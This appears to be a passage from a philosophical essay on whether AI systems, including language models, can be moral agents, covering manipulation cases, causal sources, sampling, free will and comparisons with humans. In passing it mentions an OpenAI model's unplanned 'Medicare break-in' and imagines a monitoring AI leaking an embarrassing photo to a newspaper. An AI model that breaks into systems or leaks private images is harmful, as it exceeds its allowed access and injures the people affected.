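In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014), Hew argues that an artificial agent deserves moral praise only if external humans did not supply all of its rules for behaviour or all of the mechanisms that give it those rules. He thinks such machines would differ greatly from existing technology and are unlikely. With foreseeable technologies, he says, humans will keep all responsibility for how machines behave.

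This argument still applies to machine learning, even though engineers do not write most of the rules that a trained system follows. MENACE, the matchbox machine, shows why. After a few hundred games, its preference for one move over another reflects its wins and losses, and its operator may not know which moves it now favours. But Donald Michie decided how each result should change the beads, so a human being supplied the mechanism through which the games helped to form MENACE's rules.

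Language models are similar. Their developers choose the training text, the measure of success and the procedure that adjusts the weights. The text comes from many writers who had no plan for the model, and developers can also let a model learn from whether the programs it writes run. So the developers do not supply all the model's rules, but Hew's second requirement still excludes the model because they supply the mechanism.

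If a model rewrote its own training procedure, it would supply part of the mechanism by which it learns, but it would do so using abilities it got from the original procedure. No agent, including a baby, can supply its own first way of learning. Hew's requirement still lets babies grow into moral agents, because no human designed the way they learn. He therefore needs to explain why it matters that the mechanism came from people rather than nature.

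### Owning one's values

Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even in a deterministic world. They judge whether an action is free by the kind of process that produces it. One of their standards is responsiveness to reasons, which Semler also requires of moral agents. Harry Frankfurt proposed another, that an agent should act on desires it wants to have. A reluctant addict who takes a drug fails this test because he wishes he did not want it.

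Both standards concern what an agent is like now. As Zacharus Gudmunsen explains in *Artificial Moral Agency*, examples of manipulation have persuaded many compatibilists that an agent's history matters too. In one, by Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who enjoys her work. Her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. After failing to talk her out of it, their dean has scientists replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life. We can suppose that she is as responsive to reasons as Ann and that her desires fit together as well as Ann's do. Many people still think that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

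John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza can explain the difference. They require the mechanism that produces an action to be responsive to reasons and to be the agent's own. Beth's new way of making decisions is not her own, because the scientists bypassed her when they installed it. Frankfurt denies that there is a difference to explain. He thinks Beth is responsible if she identifies with the desires she acts on, because "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

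Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply a historical standard to robots. According to Gudmunsen, they accept that an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic world if its choices come from goals and values that are authentically its own. They think a designed robot fails this condition. But the robot's case differs from Beth's, because the scientists overrode values she already had, and a new robot has none to override. A better comparison would be a person whom somebody had designed.

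### The zygote case

Mele describes such a person. In a deterministic world, a being called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the whole world and all the laws of nature, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later Mary's son, Ernie, thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best, and does it for that reason, which brings about the event. Ernie has ideal self-control, and Diana has not interfered with him since he was a single cell.

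In this version, Diana cares about only one of Ernie's acts, so her plan might affect his responsibility only for that act. In a variation, she plans everything he ever does.

Compatibilists who say that Ernie is not responsible have to explain how he differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose zygote also led inevitably to everything she does. Mele suggests that they should accept that Ernie is free and responsible. Fischer accepts this, although he thinks Beth is not responsible. Diana gave Ernie his way of making decisions without replacing one he already had.

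A trained model resembles Ernie because its developers made it for a purpose and it had no earlier values. But the developers know much less than Diana, who foresees every act, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have planned the Medicare break-in. Derk Pereboom's example of a man called Plum is closer to the model's case. Fallible neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this later leads him to commit a murder, as they intended. They shape his general dispositions, much as developers shape a model's. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible, because the programming was beyond his control.

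Further training might make a model more like Beth. Suppose a model refuses to write misleading advertisements, and its owner retrains it until it writes them. The retraining overrides one of the model's values if the model valued honesty, but not if it merely tended to produce refusals. So we cannot tell whether Beth or Ernie is the better comparison until we know whether the model had values before it was retrained.

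Mele also stipulates that Ernie is a rational person with excellent self-control, which would have to be shown for a model. If Ernie is responsible, it follows only that being designed does not in itself prevent responsibility, and a model still has to meet the other conditions.

### Is another agent's plan different from genes and upbringing?

Defenders of machine agency often reply that humans don't choose their genes or childhood either. Behdadi and Munthe summarise this reply as the claim that a condition excluding machines because somebody designed them does not distinguish them from humans. This argument compares how machines and humans came to be as they are, whereas the earlier comparison with neurons was about how they work.

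Critics can agree that outside forces shape everyone and still think it matters whether one of those forces was another agent. Gudmunsen defends a view of this kind, using Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source. The causal source of an action is whatever has the strongest and most reliable connection with it. When you decide to go home, the source is normally your decision, because in many circumstances you would go if you decided to and stay if you did not. If a kidnapper were going to take you home whatever you decided, the source would be the kidnapper.

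Hannah Tierney and David Glick point out that a driver who crashes after hitting a pothole while not paying attention is surely responsible, even if the pothole turns out to be the causal source of the crash. Gudmunsen therefore counts only other agents as such sources. On his view, someone is not autonomous in performing an act, and cannot be responsible for it, if another agent's action is its causal source, even if that agent did not intend the act. If Diana foresaw that having Ernie would change what Mary valued and did, she would have manipulated Mary too, even if that was only a side effect.

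Ordinary parents do not threaten their children's autonomy in this way. They decide to have a child, but chance and evolution determine its genes, and their influence is seldom the strongest cause of what it does as an adult. Gudmunsen thinks a cult does threaten the autonomy of people it indoctrinates from birth. He thinks the same of the designers of existing machines, including machines that learn, because he thinks the designers are the causal source of most of what the machines do. He concludes that design usually undermines autonomy but need not. Designers could set up a process in which artificial agents evolve, and natural forces would then be the source of the agents' actions.

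This account works best for behaviour that designers want. If an early version of the travel program had booked flights to the wrong cities, its designers would have altered it until it stopped, so their plan is reliably connected with correct bookings. OpenAI's plan is not connected in this way with the Medicare break-in, since OpenAI would presumably have tried to remove the tendency if it had noticed it. Gudmunsen says we can trace every detail of a designed agent's actions back to its design. But we can also trace everything a child does back to her parents' decision to have her, and he rightly says that this does not make their decision the causal source. By his test, a model might be most autonomous when it does something its makers never wanted.

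In another of Mele's examples, an electrical field, rather than a team of scientists, gives Beth her new values. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth would be autonomous, because no other agent changed her. That is hard to believe, since she had no more say in the change than when the scientists made it. A simpler explanation is that she loses her autonomy in both cases because something bypassed her own values. This explanation does not imply that Ernie or a newly trained model lacks autonomy, since neither had values to bypass.

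The philosopher Chomanski worries about artificial servants programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in serving human needs. Such a servant might be able to reflect on its desires, but it would be very unlikely to choose another career. Chomanski calls designing servants this way manipulative, and he may be right that nobody should do it. But that wouldn't mean the servant could never be responsible for anything. Parents who push their daughter into music from the age of three may wrong her too, but she can still be to blame if she becomes a music teacher and bullies her pupils.

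An agent's ability to revise its values seems to matter more to its autonomy than where those values came from. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems with people raised under severe oppression. Training, data and feedback impose values on these systems, and the systems cannot critically revise them. Some people raised under oppression can revise theirs. A woman whose family taught her that women should not vote may change her mind when she hears a good argument, even though her family and schools also taught her how to argue. If a machine could revise its values in this way, the fact that people gave it its first values would be a weak reason to deny its autonomy.

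### Do language models choose?

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a score. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. Suppose the only candidates are "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is about 73 per cent. It rises to 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 per cent at a temperature of 2. The program then samples, which means that it draws a token at random with these probabilities.

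Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a random draw makes the output vary but does not make the model its author. This is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who hopes sampling will provide the freedom Johnson finds missing. But it does not show that models never choose. We can remove the randomness by setting the program to always take the highest-scoring token, and the scoring stays the same. If a model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that scores "yes" above "no".

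Keshet's broader argument also covers this computation. He holds that responsibility requires commitment, which involves taking an action as one's own and being able to answer for it. A man who deliberately deceives a friend expresses a commitment, however bad, but a man who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure does not. Commitment requires states that mean something to the agent and not only to those who interpret it. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned but not made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks a language model's output likewise means nothing to the model.

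Keshet bases part of his case on the claim that a model is trained to predict the next token in existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage of training, but developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model does learn from the results of what it produces. Keshet could reply that rewards give the model new habits rather than commitments, but he would need to support that claim without relying on the absence of sampling.

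Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. Drawing on Dennett and List, he argues that they have "functional free will", which has the same three conditions as List's account: intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that control means the agent's own states, not chance or outside coercion, cause its actions. Martela therefore agrees with Keshet that randomness is not freedom.

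Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both seem to meet all three conditions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume that the latest AI agents have free will in order to understand and predict them. The drone adds little evidence about real systems, because Martela could choose its abilities. Voyager is better evidence if we would still need to assume it has free will once we understood how it worked. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) also uses a pragmatic notion of free will.

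Free will in this sense would not make either agent a moral agent. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela thinks we still need to give AI a moral compass.

### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Formosa and colleagues set a higher standard than Martela. They say full autonomy requires values that are authentically the agent's own, the ability to reflect on them critically, and attitudes such as self-respect. A model can produce the words "I respect myself" without having any self-respect. The agent also needs a decent range of options. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, who can choose to drink his last drop of water now or later, but that choice doesn't let him direct his own life.

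Some of the disagreement is about facts. Formosa and colleagues say that systems such as ChatGPT cannot learn from experience as it happens, while the agents that interest Martela have memories and adjust their tactics in response to feedback. The travel program, for example, learns from complaints although its weights stay fixed. Both descriptions may be accurate, because they are about different systems, and evidence about one kind does not settle what the other can do.

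Keshet also says a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two answers. Researchers could test this by showing the model both answers, asking which it stands by, and checking whether it keeps to its reply in later tasks that give it a reason to break a promise. A model that reliably kept to its reply would have the capacity he denies. If it instead agreed with whichever answer the researcher seemed to prefer, that would be good evidence for Keshet's view.

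Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew how a system worked. Suppose somebody tells an agent to explore a Minecraft world, and the agent decides to make a pickaxe. Martela can say that it set itself a goal, while Formosa and colleagues can say that it was only pursuing the goal somebody gave it. They disagree about whether an agent must be able to question its most general goal as well as choose the steps towards it. Most people can question their general goals at least occasionally. An employee can ask whether her project is worth doing, and may resign if she decides that it is not.

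Keshet's standard is harder to apply than either of these. A model might make its answers about promises consistent, act on them even when doing so was to its disadvantage, and abandon a goal after hearing a good objection to it. It would have done most of what leads us to call a person committed. Keshet could still deny that the model was committed, on the ground that none of this meant anything to it, and no further test of its behavior would prove him wrong.

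## Is equivalence to humans a coherent standard?

Keshet and Martela both compare machines with humans, but Martela looks for goals and control, while Keshet looks for commitment. Humans have all of these, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them a machine needs to be a moral agent.

### Circularity

A typical adult can understand reasons, feel guilt and keep a promise. She also has a liver, sleeps at night and was once a child. To decide which of her features a machine must share, we need to know what makes her a moral agent. But if we knew that, we could look for it in the machine directly and would not need the comparison.

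The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant made a similar point about examples of goodness in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. He says that before we take someone as a model, we must judge by moral principles whether he deserves to be one. We could not recognise even Jesus as holy without comparing him with our idea of moral perfection. Kant was writing about good people rather than moral agents in general, but it seems that we can likewise take an adult human as a model of a moral agent only if we already have some idea of what a moral agent is.

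A defender can reply that people often recognise clear cases of something before they have a theory of it. Goldsmiths could tell gold from lead long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and having samples of gold helped chemists find out what gold is. Similarly, we blame an ordinary adult for hitting somebody, but not a baby, a man having a seizure, or a man whom somebody else drugged into a rage. Having a liver can't explain the difference, because they all have one, but the baby lacks understanding and the two men lack control. We can therefore learn from our judgements about particular people that understanding and control matter, without assuming a theory of moral agency.

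This is a good reply, but the method can only show whether a feature matters if humans differ in it. Every human is alive and has a body, so comparing humans cannot show whether a moral agent needs to be alive or have a body. It is also hard to show this way whether consciousness matters. A sleepwalker may experience nothing, but he also cannot use most of what he knows, so we can't tell which of these excuses him. The method is therefore least helpful about several of the features that people dispute in machines.

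In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, Parthemore and Whitby (2012) argue that a moral agent must be alive, because they adopt the view that only living systems are capable of meaning. They define life broadly enough to include an artificial system that continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. Whether or not this argument succeeds, it concerns life and meaning, not resemblance to human beings. They also call the question about artefacts a "red herring", because the larger question is what any agent needs to be a moral agent.

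### Strict and loose standards

The defender might still propose one standard of equivalence for all machines. A standard that requires a human body and a human childhood excludes every machine by definition, while one that requires only that a system respond to its surroundings and pursue a goal admits thermostats and companies.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe a related difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem. A criterion that excludes machines from practices such as blaming may also exclude some humans who belong in them, and one that includes all those humans may let in machines that do not belong. Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding which animals have moral status. Behdadi and Munthe are not sure how serious the problem is for machines.

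A standard for moral agency can be strict about one feature and ignore another. Choosing a standard would be a very serious problem if every possible standard lay on a single line from strict to loose, but they don't. Semler's requirement that moral agents respond to moral reasons excludes an ordinary thermostat, which cannot treat a sick man's need for warmth as a reason to ignore its setting. The requirement does not specify what an agent must be made of. It might admit some companies, but this is not obviously a fault, since List has independent reasons for regarding companies as agents.

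One way to check a standard is to apply it to people. In *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby complain that some of the rules people want to build into robots set a standard that even clear moral agents cannot meet. They would hold machines to no higher standard than humans can achieve, but they would raise the standard for both. For example, they think few people would accept "it was the lesser of two evils" as an excuse from a machine, and conclude that people should not accept it from themselves either. They are discussing how well agents should behave, but the same check works for moral agency. A proposed requirement that would exclude most ordinary adults is too strict.

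The defender can therefore find a standard between the two extremes, but has to explain why responding to reasons matters and having human DNA does not. The objection from circularity is correct that this explanation has to come from an account of moral agency, because the word "equivalent" does not supply it.

### Variation among human beings

Adults differ in how much they know about right and wrong, how well they control themselves and how easily anger sways them. Children acquire these abilities gradually, so there is no single human profile for a machine to match.

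The defender can say that a machine only has to match some human moral agent, not an average one. Human variation then makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, because the machine could match any one of billions of people. But a machine may combine features in a way that no human does. A language-model agent might explain the ethics of promising better than most adults, yet have no record the next morning of a promise it made. Most people who understand promises can also remember making them, so we seldom need to ask how much each ability contributes to their responsibility. We do need to ask this about such a machine, and we can't find the answer by comparing it with any human.

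Another reply is that moral agency comes in degrees. Wendell Wallach, who developed the idea with Colin Allen, places all technology on a continuum, from everyday objects without moral agency to sentient robots with full moral agency. According to Yale Scientific, the continuum's two dimensions are autonomy, which is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, which depends on which inputs it can use to make decisions. A hammer has neither, but a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace.

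If moral agency lies on a continuum, children can have less of it than adults and gain more as they grow up. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we might treat very advanced machines similarly, revising our view of their agency and responsibility as they develop.

However, two dimensions do not give a single ranking. Suppose we give three agents invented scores from 0 to 10 on each dimension.

| | Autonomy | Sensitivity | Sum | Product |
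|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless lorry | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Program that only gives moral advice | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Ten-year-old child | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

All three agents have the same total if we add their scores, but the child has the highest if we multiply them. Multiplying seems better because great power does not make up for a complete inability to take values into account. A missile with an autonomy of 10 and a sensitivity of 0 would have the same sum as the child, but a product of 0. Again, this is a claim about what moral agents need, and we cannot derive it from the scale.

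Moral agency more plausibly requires sensitivity to values than sensitivity to just any input. By this standard the thermostat has no moral agency, because it registers the temperature but not that cold is bad for anybody. If any input counted, it would have a little. Requiring sensitivity to values still allows moral agency to have degrees, without extending it to everything that has a sensor.

Even if the abilities have degrees, moral agency itself might not. John Rawls used the comparison of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside although some are nearer the centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant similarly holds that people have the same basic moral status however far they have developed their moral capacities, and this almost always includes infants. That status is a matter of dignity and rights and does not require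 moral agency, since infants do not deserve blame for anything. But moral agency could have the same structure, with a minimum level of ability that every moral agent reaches and many exceed.

### Equivalence as definition and as evidence

From 1889 to 1960, a metre was defined as the distance between two marks on a particular metal bar kept near Paris. A rod was a metre long because it matched the bar. But when someone measures a shelf with a tape, the match is only evidence of the shelf's length, since the tape may have stretched.

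Equivalence to humans could serve as a standard for moral agency in two ways. On the constitutive reading, matching us makes a machine a moral agent, just as matching the standard metre bar once made a rod a metre long. On the evidential reading, matching us is fallible evidence that the machine is a moral agent.

The constitutive reading is hard to believe. If aliens kept promises, argued about justice and apologised for treating each other unfairly, this reading would count them as moral agents because they resembled humans, even if they had never met any. It is more natural to say they would be moral agents because of what they understood and could do.

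Premise 1 of the argument from equivalence is that humans are moral agents because they have certain features, F. This suggests that a machine's likeness to humans would not explain its moral agency. If a machine has F, it is a moral agent for the same reason we are, and its likeness to us is a by-product. If it has a substitute for F, the defender must say what F and the substitute have in common that could ground moral agency, and that common feature would then be the explanation.

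Behdadi and Munthe read Linda Johansson as taking an evidential approach. She accepts that moral agency may require desires, beliefs and perhaps consciousness, but proposes that when something shows the usual observable signs of these states, we should treat it as if it had them. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, she can therefore keep mental states in the definition of a moral agent.

How much a sign tells us depends on how often it would appear without the thing it is a sign of. Suppose a woman has broken a promise, and we think it 50 per cent likely that she understands why this was wrong. Suppose also that people who understand apologise 90 per cent of the time, and people who do not understand apologise 10 per cent of the time. If she apologises, the probability that she understands rises to

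(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose a language model has learnt from millions of apologies and would apologise 80 per cent of the time even if it understood nothing. Replacing 0.1 with 0.8 in the calculation gives only about 0.53. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the same likeness to human beings can be strong evidence in one machine and weak evidence in another that was trained to sound like us.

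The evidential reading avoids the dilemma between strict and loose standards because it needs no sharp line between matching and not matching. A close match in many respects may be strong evidence of moral agency, and a loose match very weak evidence. The thermostat's ability to keep a room warm is no evidence of moral agency, because most things that can do this are not moral agents.

It also avoids the objection from variation. Doctors can recognise the same disease from different symptoms in different patients, and we can likewise recognise moral agency in both a cautious accountant and an impulsive teenager. If a machine has an unusual combination of features, we should be less confident that it is a moral agent, but we need not exclude it just because it matches no human profile.

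Circularity is harder to avoid, because equivalence to humans can be a sign of moral agency only if moral agency is something other than that equivalence. Doctors treated fever as a sign of illness before they knew what caused it, but they could also see whether the patient got worse. We have no such independent check on whether a machine is a moral agent. So even on the evidential reading, we need an account of moral agency that does not define it as being like us.

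### Kant's rational beings

Kant derives the moral law from the concept of a rational being, not from human nature, because he thinks the law must hold for every rational being. He says the command not to lie, for example, applies to all rational beings, not only humans. Human nature becomes relevant when people apply the law. For example, they need experience to judge which cases it covers, and they have inclinations that conflict with it.

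For Kant, the moral law applies to human beings because they are rational, much as theorems about triangles apply to a wooden triangle because it is a triangle, not because it is wooden. The law would bind an angel, an alien or a machine in the same way if it were rational in the required sense. A theory can therefore include human beings without making resemblance to them the standard.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a competent moral person in Kant's sense must take herself to be free, recognise requirements that apply whatever she wants, and govern herself by them through her own reason. The encyclopedia describes AI systems that conceive of themselves in this way as a distant prospect. But one can reject Kant's condition and still, like him, set a standard that is not limited to humans. Véliz's claim that a moral agent must be able to feel sets such a standard,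 since any being that feels can meet it.

A critic may suspect that Kant modeled his rational being on human beings. Kant begins the *Groundwork* with ordinary people's ideas about duty, and he might have mistaken a human way of thinking for reason itself. He can answer that how we discover a principle is separate from what makes it valid. Children learn to add by counting on their fingers, but two and two would make four even if nobody had fingers. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it does not prove that Kant identified the right principle, which depends on the reasons for each part of his condition.

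On Kant's account, being a moral agent also differs from behaving well. White's *Autonomous Reboot* discusses a challenge by Ryan Tonkens, who thinks that people who build ethical machines want them never to do wrong. But a Kantian agent must be free, which Tonkens takes to mean that it must sometimes be able to act immorally. A robot that could only follow its rules might satisfy its builders completely and still not be a moral agent. White contrasts Kant's approach with that of Thomas Powers, who recommends looking at "the equivalence of right acts, whether they issue from a machine or a human". Two acts can be equally right even if only one of the agents could have refused to act.

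Kant's theory doesn't settle whether a particular machine meets his condition, but comparing the machine with human beings can provide evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's reasons for regarding other people as moral persons often rely on an analogy between how we must regard ourselves and how they appear to regard themselves. The analogy is weaker for a creature very unlike us, especially one that might only be imitating us. Still, requiring certainty would be too strict, because Kant thinks we can never be sure that even our own acts came from duty rather than hidden self-interest.

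### Can we do without the comparison?

Some philosophers would prefer to stop asking whether machines are equivalent to human moral agents. Brey proposes "structural ethics", which studies networks of people and things. To find out whether a system of surveillance cameras protects privacy, he would examine the cameras, the software, the operators, the rules they follow and the room where they view the pictures. He calls all of these moral factors, which can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving, while a pothole that slows cars down is an accidental one. Only human beings bear responsibility where artefacts are involved.

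This approach lets us study the moral effects of cameras and potholes without asking whether they are moral agents. But Brey means it only to supplement the ethics of individuals, in which we mostly appeal to people instead of redesigning them. Suppose an AI system monitors the cameras and sends an embarrassing picture to a newspaper. We could only alter the program, or we could also ask it to justify what it did and take its answer seriously. To choose, we have to know whether it can deliberate about right and wrong. Brey recognises this, since he returns to his three features of moral agents when he discusses intelligent machines.

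Relational approaches are a more radical alternative. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025) describes the traditional criteria for moral standing, such as rationality, sentience and species membership, as anthropocentric and essentialist. Coeckelbergh's *Towards a social-relational approach* suggests that what matters is how a robot's features appear to us, in our relations with it and within the wider society, and that we do not need certain knowledge of its real features.

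This proposal concerns what we owe to robots, but Behdadi and Munthe report that Coeckelbergh has defended a similar one for responsibility. On that view, we can hold a machine responsible because doing so serves social goals, even if the machine is not a moral agent.

Coeckelbergh relies on appearances, so he does not need to verify hidden features such as consciousness. But human likeness strongly affects how things appear to us. A program may seem to mean well when it runs in a robot with a face and a gentle voice, but not when it runs in a grey box. The comparison with humans still influences how we treat the machine, without anyone having asked whether the likeness is relevant.

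People can also relate to the same machine in different ways. Suppose a care robot gives a widow the wrong pills. She regards it as a friend and forgives it, while her son regards it as a faulty appliance and wants to scrap it. The customs of their society might show which reaction is normal, but not which is right. Slave-owning societies had settled customs for treating people as property, and we criticise those customs partly by pointing to what enslaved people could think, feel and choose. A relational philosopher may reply that slave owners also appealed to people's features when they claimed that enslaved people lacked reason. But those claims were false, and we can say so only by referring to the features enslaved people really had.

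Behdadi and Munthe propose a more practical change. They would ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking what conditions a moral agent must meet. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do and its effects on relationships between people. They think this discussion could do without the term "moral agent".

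One advantage is that the answer can differ between practices. If a program recommends when to send patients home, a hospital might require it to give reasons and accept corrections, but refuse to let it take the blame for a death. The hospital would not need to decide whether the program was equivalent to a doctor in every respect that matters to moral agency.

The hospital would still need to know whether the program is equivalent to a doctor in some narrower respects. When a doctor explains a decision, her colleagues assume that the explanation has something to do with why she made it. When they correct her, they expect her to remember the next day. If the program is not like her in these respects, asking it for reasons and correcting it would be pointless.

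Good social effects cannot settle who should take part either. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should hold infants and people with grave intellectual disabilities responsible if this had social value. Most people would say no, because infants and some of these people lack abilities that responsibility requires. If so, those abilities would seem to matter for machines too. Behdadi and Munthe can accept this, because they allow the features from the older debate to count as considerations in the new one. Stenseke has since proposed a theory meant to bridge capacity-based and practice-based approaches.

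When we are unsure whether a machine is a moral agent, Behdadi and Munthe would rather wrongly treat it as one than wrongly exclude it. This would give the hospital a reason to listen to the program's explanations even if it doubted that the program understood them, but not a reason to hold the program responsible for a patient's death in place of the doctors who relied on it or the company that sold it.
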